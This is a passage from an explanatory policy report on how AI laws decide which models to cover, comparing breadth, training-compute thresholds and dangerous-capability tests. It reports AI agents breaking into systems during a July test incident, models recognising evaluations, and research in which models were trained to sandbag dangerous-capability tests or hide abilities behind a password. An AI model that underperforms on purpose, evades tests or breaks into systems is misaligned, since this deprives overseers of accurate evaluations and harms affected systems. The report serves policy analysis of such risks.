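| Performance | how well it does them | somebody must set a pass mark for each task |
| Adaptability | how easily it learns new tasks from a few examples or none | some systems without a fixed purpose can't do this |
| Emergence | whether new abilities appear as the model grows | nobody can reliably predict this, and not seeing it proves little |

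O\*NET, an American database of occupations, already lists about 19,500 tasks. But it counts "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them separately, so a model could earn several points for a single skill. O\*NET also lists 300 broader activities, which overlap less, but it is harder to say whether a model has done one of them.

A regulator can't count tasks without also deciding how well a model must do them. A crude autocomplete program could in principle finish any report, but badly. The regulator might therefore use this measure:

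breadth = number of tasks with a score of at least c ÷ number of tasks tested

Here c is the pass mark. Suppose model A scores 60 per cent on each of ten tasks, while model B scores 100 per cent on five and 20 per cent on the rest. With a pass mark of 50, A's breadth is 1 and B's is 0.5. Raising the pass mark to 70 reduces A's breadth to 0 and leaves B's at 0.5. Which model is more general therefore depends on the pass mark, and the phrase "significant generality" gives no basis for choosing one.

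Nicolas Moës of The Future Society proposed a more official version of the test in 2022. A European Benchmarking Institute would run a standard set of tests for generality, and a system that scored above a fixed percentage would count as general-purpose. Until that existed, he would have accepted a rule based on a set number of tasks, such as ten, from an official list. A fixed threshold would give companies more certainty than the Act's wording does, but they would also know exactly which score to stay below to avoid being covered.

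Uuk and colleagues worried about this kind of gaming, which would be fairly easy because a developer could train a model to refuse some tasks and remove the refusals later. Narrow products built on a broad model can also be less narrow than they look. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game based on GPT-3, could get it to do much of what GPT-3 could do by writing the right prompts. Uuk and colleagues proposed counting a system as general-purpose if it passed an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches. A company would then have to keep its system below every threshold to avoid the label, but a mistake in setting any one of them could cause harmless systems to be included.

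Even a perfect measure of a model's breadth wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous. Breadth is therefore a poor trigger for duties meant to prevent a cyberattack, though it is a sensible one for the duty to inform downstream companies.

### The case for counting compute

A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens before training starts, so it can calculate the training compute in advance with the formula given earlier. No other trigger offers a reliable figure for a model that doesn't exist yet. The calculation is simple, and an inspector can compare the developer's figure with its electricity use or its bill for renting computers. Compute also predicts general performance reasonably well for models of the same generation, so it gives some idea of which models to examine for new abilities.

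In 2024, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using compute as a first filter to identify models for regulators to examine. They thought compute should not by itself determine what safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's laboratory, argued the same year that the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast for a fixed threshold to work.

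Events soon supported Hooker's point that a model trained with less compute can be more capable. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much, yet DeepSeek reported that its own model did better on most benchmarks. The compute threshold alone puts only the weaker model, Llama, in the stricter tier.

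**Distillation** can widen the gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". In January 2025 DeepSeek trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples made with DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. By DeepSeek's figures, the student then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition, compared with 9.3 per cent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

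Alibaba had used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original model. If DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 1/4,500 as much. Recital 111 also counts the computation used to generate synthetic examples, but this would be just as small. If a law also counted the teacher's own training, any student of a teacher above the threshold would be above it too, even a student trained only to summarise emails.

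**Compute used to run a model** isn't included in the figure for training compute. A model can write out much longer reasoning, make hundreds of attempts and keep the best one, or run as many copies that divide up the work. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who knew only the models' training compute could not have predicted how many copies OpenAI would run or what they could do together. But running many copies costs money, which limits how many people can do it.

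Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. A general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants, and these uses have hardly any risks in common. They share the model's technical properties, such as its size and compute, which are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues argue that a rule based on these properties will be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They would rather regulate uses and their effects, and use technical proxies sparingly.

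The amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk of discrimination in tenant screening, where a model trained with 10^24 FLOP can discriminate as easily as one trained with a hundred times as much. Compute is a better, though still rough, guide to the risk of hacking or help with weapons, because these require skills that weak models lack. A regulator who waited to see how people used a model with those skills might act too late.

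### Which way to move the line

If compute is an imperfect proxy, legislators can adjust the threshold, but people who agree that 10^25 floating-point operations is out of date may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can train equally capable models with less compute, while bigger data centres are a reason to raise it, because more models will exceed it.

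Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act came into force in August 2024 would need only 10^25 ÷ 2^3.5, or about 9 × 10^23, in December 2026, 28 months later. If 10^25 marked the point at which models became dangerous in 2024, the EU should have lowered the threshold by a factor of about eleven by now.

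More companies can now afford large training runs. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of these would be far behind the best. That is a reason to raise the threshold, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered all models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, it would capture 14 to 16 new models each year.

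A moving threshold suits a law meant to monitor the frontier, where unknown abilities are likely to appear first. It is a poor fit for a law against known dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon is no safer once a competitor has trained a bigger one. Legislators therefore have to decide which purpose the threshold serves before setting it.

The procedure for changing the number also matters, because a rule that needs an Act of Congress every time algorithms improve will usually be out of date. The European Commission can normally change the EU's number itself. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

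### Testing for dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities avoid all these proxies. For example, a tester can check whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The AI Act allows such evidence but relies mainly on compute. Trump's Executive Order 14409 relies more on testing. He signed it on 2 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order provides for classified benchmarks, according to the summary of the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*.

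Keeping a benchmark secret stops developers from training their models on it, a practice that has spoiled many public tests. But if the benchmark is secret, a company can't tell in advance whether its model will pass, and outsiders can't check whether the test measures anything dangerous.

A test is also expensive if it has to show that a model *can't* do something. If a model fails every one of n independent attempts, statisticians can say with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate is below about:

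3 ÷ n

It takes 300 straight failures to show that a model's success rate on a task is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. The Remote Labor Index limited computing costs for its most capable agent to $150 an attempt. At that price, 300 attempts at a single task would cost $45,000, and 3,000 would cost $450,000. Rare misbehaviour is even harder to find. Anthropic found that about one in 23,500 of its test runs was involved in the break-ins it disclosed in July. A tester would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such run.

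A test result holds only for the way the tester set up the model. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on the software around it. A law based on whether a model can do a given task would have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the budget. Otherwise a developer could choose a weak set-up and report a low score.

Wang and colleagues add that a test of a fixed-purpose system only has to cover a limited range of inputs, and another tester can reproduce its results. Testers of general-purpose models have to measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions that hardly resemble real work. Testing for a particular danger can be somewhat easier, because breaking into a computer, for example, is a definite task with a visible result. Manipulation and loss of control are much harder to turn into a task of that kind.

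Another weakness of testing is that nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained, and in July the test itself caused the harm. Developers can reduce this problem by testing early, less capable versions during training, but government testers who see a model only shortly before its release can't. Executive Order 14409 asks companies for about a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

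Finally, a model may behave differently because it recognises the test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 conversations and task records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model would have to recognise tests in order to act harmless only during them, but recognising a test doesn't mean cheating on it.

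A developer could also hide an ability deliberately. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues got models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on ordinary ones. They also trained models to conceal an ability until the user typed a password. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, it certainly has that ability, but a model that fails may be unable, badly set up or concealing the ability. Test results are therefore a much better basis for bringing models under a law than for exempting them.

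### Three models that the triggers treat differently

ESM3, a model from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned from billions of protein sequences and designed a new fluorescent protein unlike any known in nature. It is very capable at designing proteins but does little else. A future model of this kind might help someone design a toxin. GPT-3, by contrast, can attempt almost anything that involves text but does most of it badly. In a third, hypothetical case, a developer distils one of the models that can hack into companies' systems, and the smaller model has 32 billion parameters and most of the original's skill.

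| Model | AGI or superintelligence by name | Breadth | Training compute | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model like ESM3 | not caught | not caught | about 10^24: below the EU's systemic-risk line | caught if the tests include biology and the model can help |
| GPT-3 | not caught | caught, unless the pass mark is high | 3 × 10^23: below the systemic-risk line | not caught |
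| Small distilled hacking model | depends on the definition | caught | about 3.5 × 10^24: below the systemic-risk line | caught if somebody tests it |

None of the three models took 10^25 operations to train, so a law that used only that threshold would treat the protein model, which might help someone make a weapon, and the distilled model, which is good at hacking, the same as GPT-3. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would catch the distilled model and just about catch the protein model. But it would also catch many ordinary chatbots, and a developer could stay below it by distilling a smaller model. A law can also set different thresholds for different training data. President Biden's order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

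Capability tests give the most sensible results in the table, if somebody runs them, but testing every model would be wasteful. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies train 200 sizeable models a year and ten of them could do serious damage. If a thorough test costs €2 million, testing all 200 costs €400 million. A compute threshold that selects 30 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, cuts the cost to €60 million but leaves two dangerous models untested. Testing the other 170 models would cost another €340 million, which is worthwhile only if the two missed models would otherwise do more than €170 million of harm each, on average.

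A cheap automated test could improve on both options. If a rough hacking test costs €20,000 per model, a regulator can run it on all 170 remaining models for €3.4 million and then examine the few that do well. It can download open models and test many of the others as an ordinary customer. This would probably find the distilled model once it was on the market, and the Commission could then designate it as having systemic risk, which the Act allows even below 10^25 FLOP. The regulator couldn't run the test on a distilled model that a company kept to itself, so the law would also need to make developers test distilled models for the dangerous abilities of the models they were distilled from.

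The AI Act has no such route for the protein model, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models and this one is too narrow to qualify, however dangerous it might be. Rules on biological research, such as controls on companies that make DNA to order, could cover it instead. Those controls would apply when a design on a computer is turned into a physical substance, whether the design came from a protein model, a chatbot or a person.
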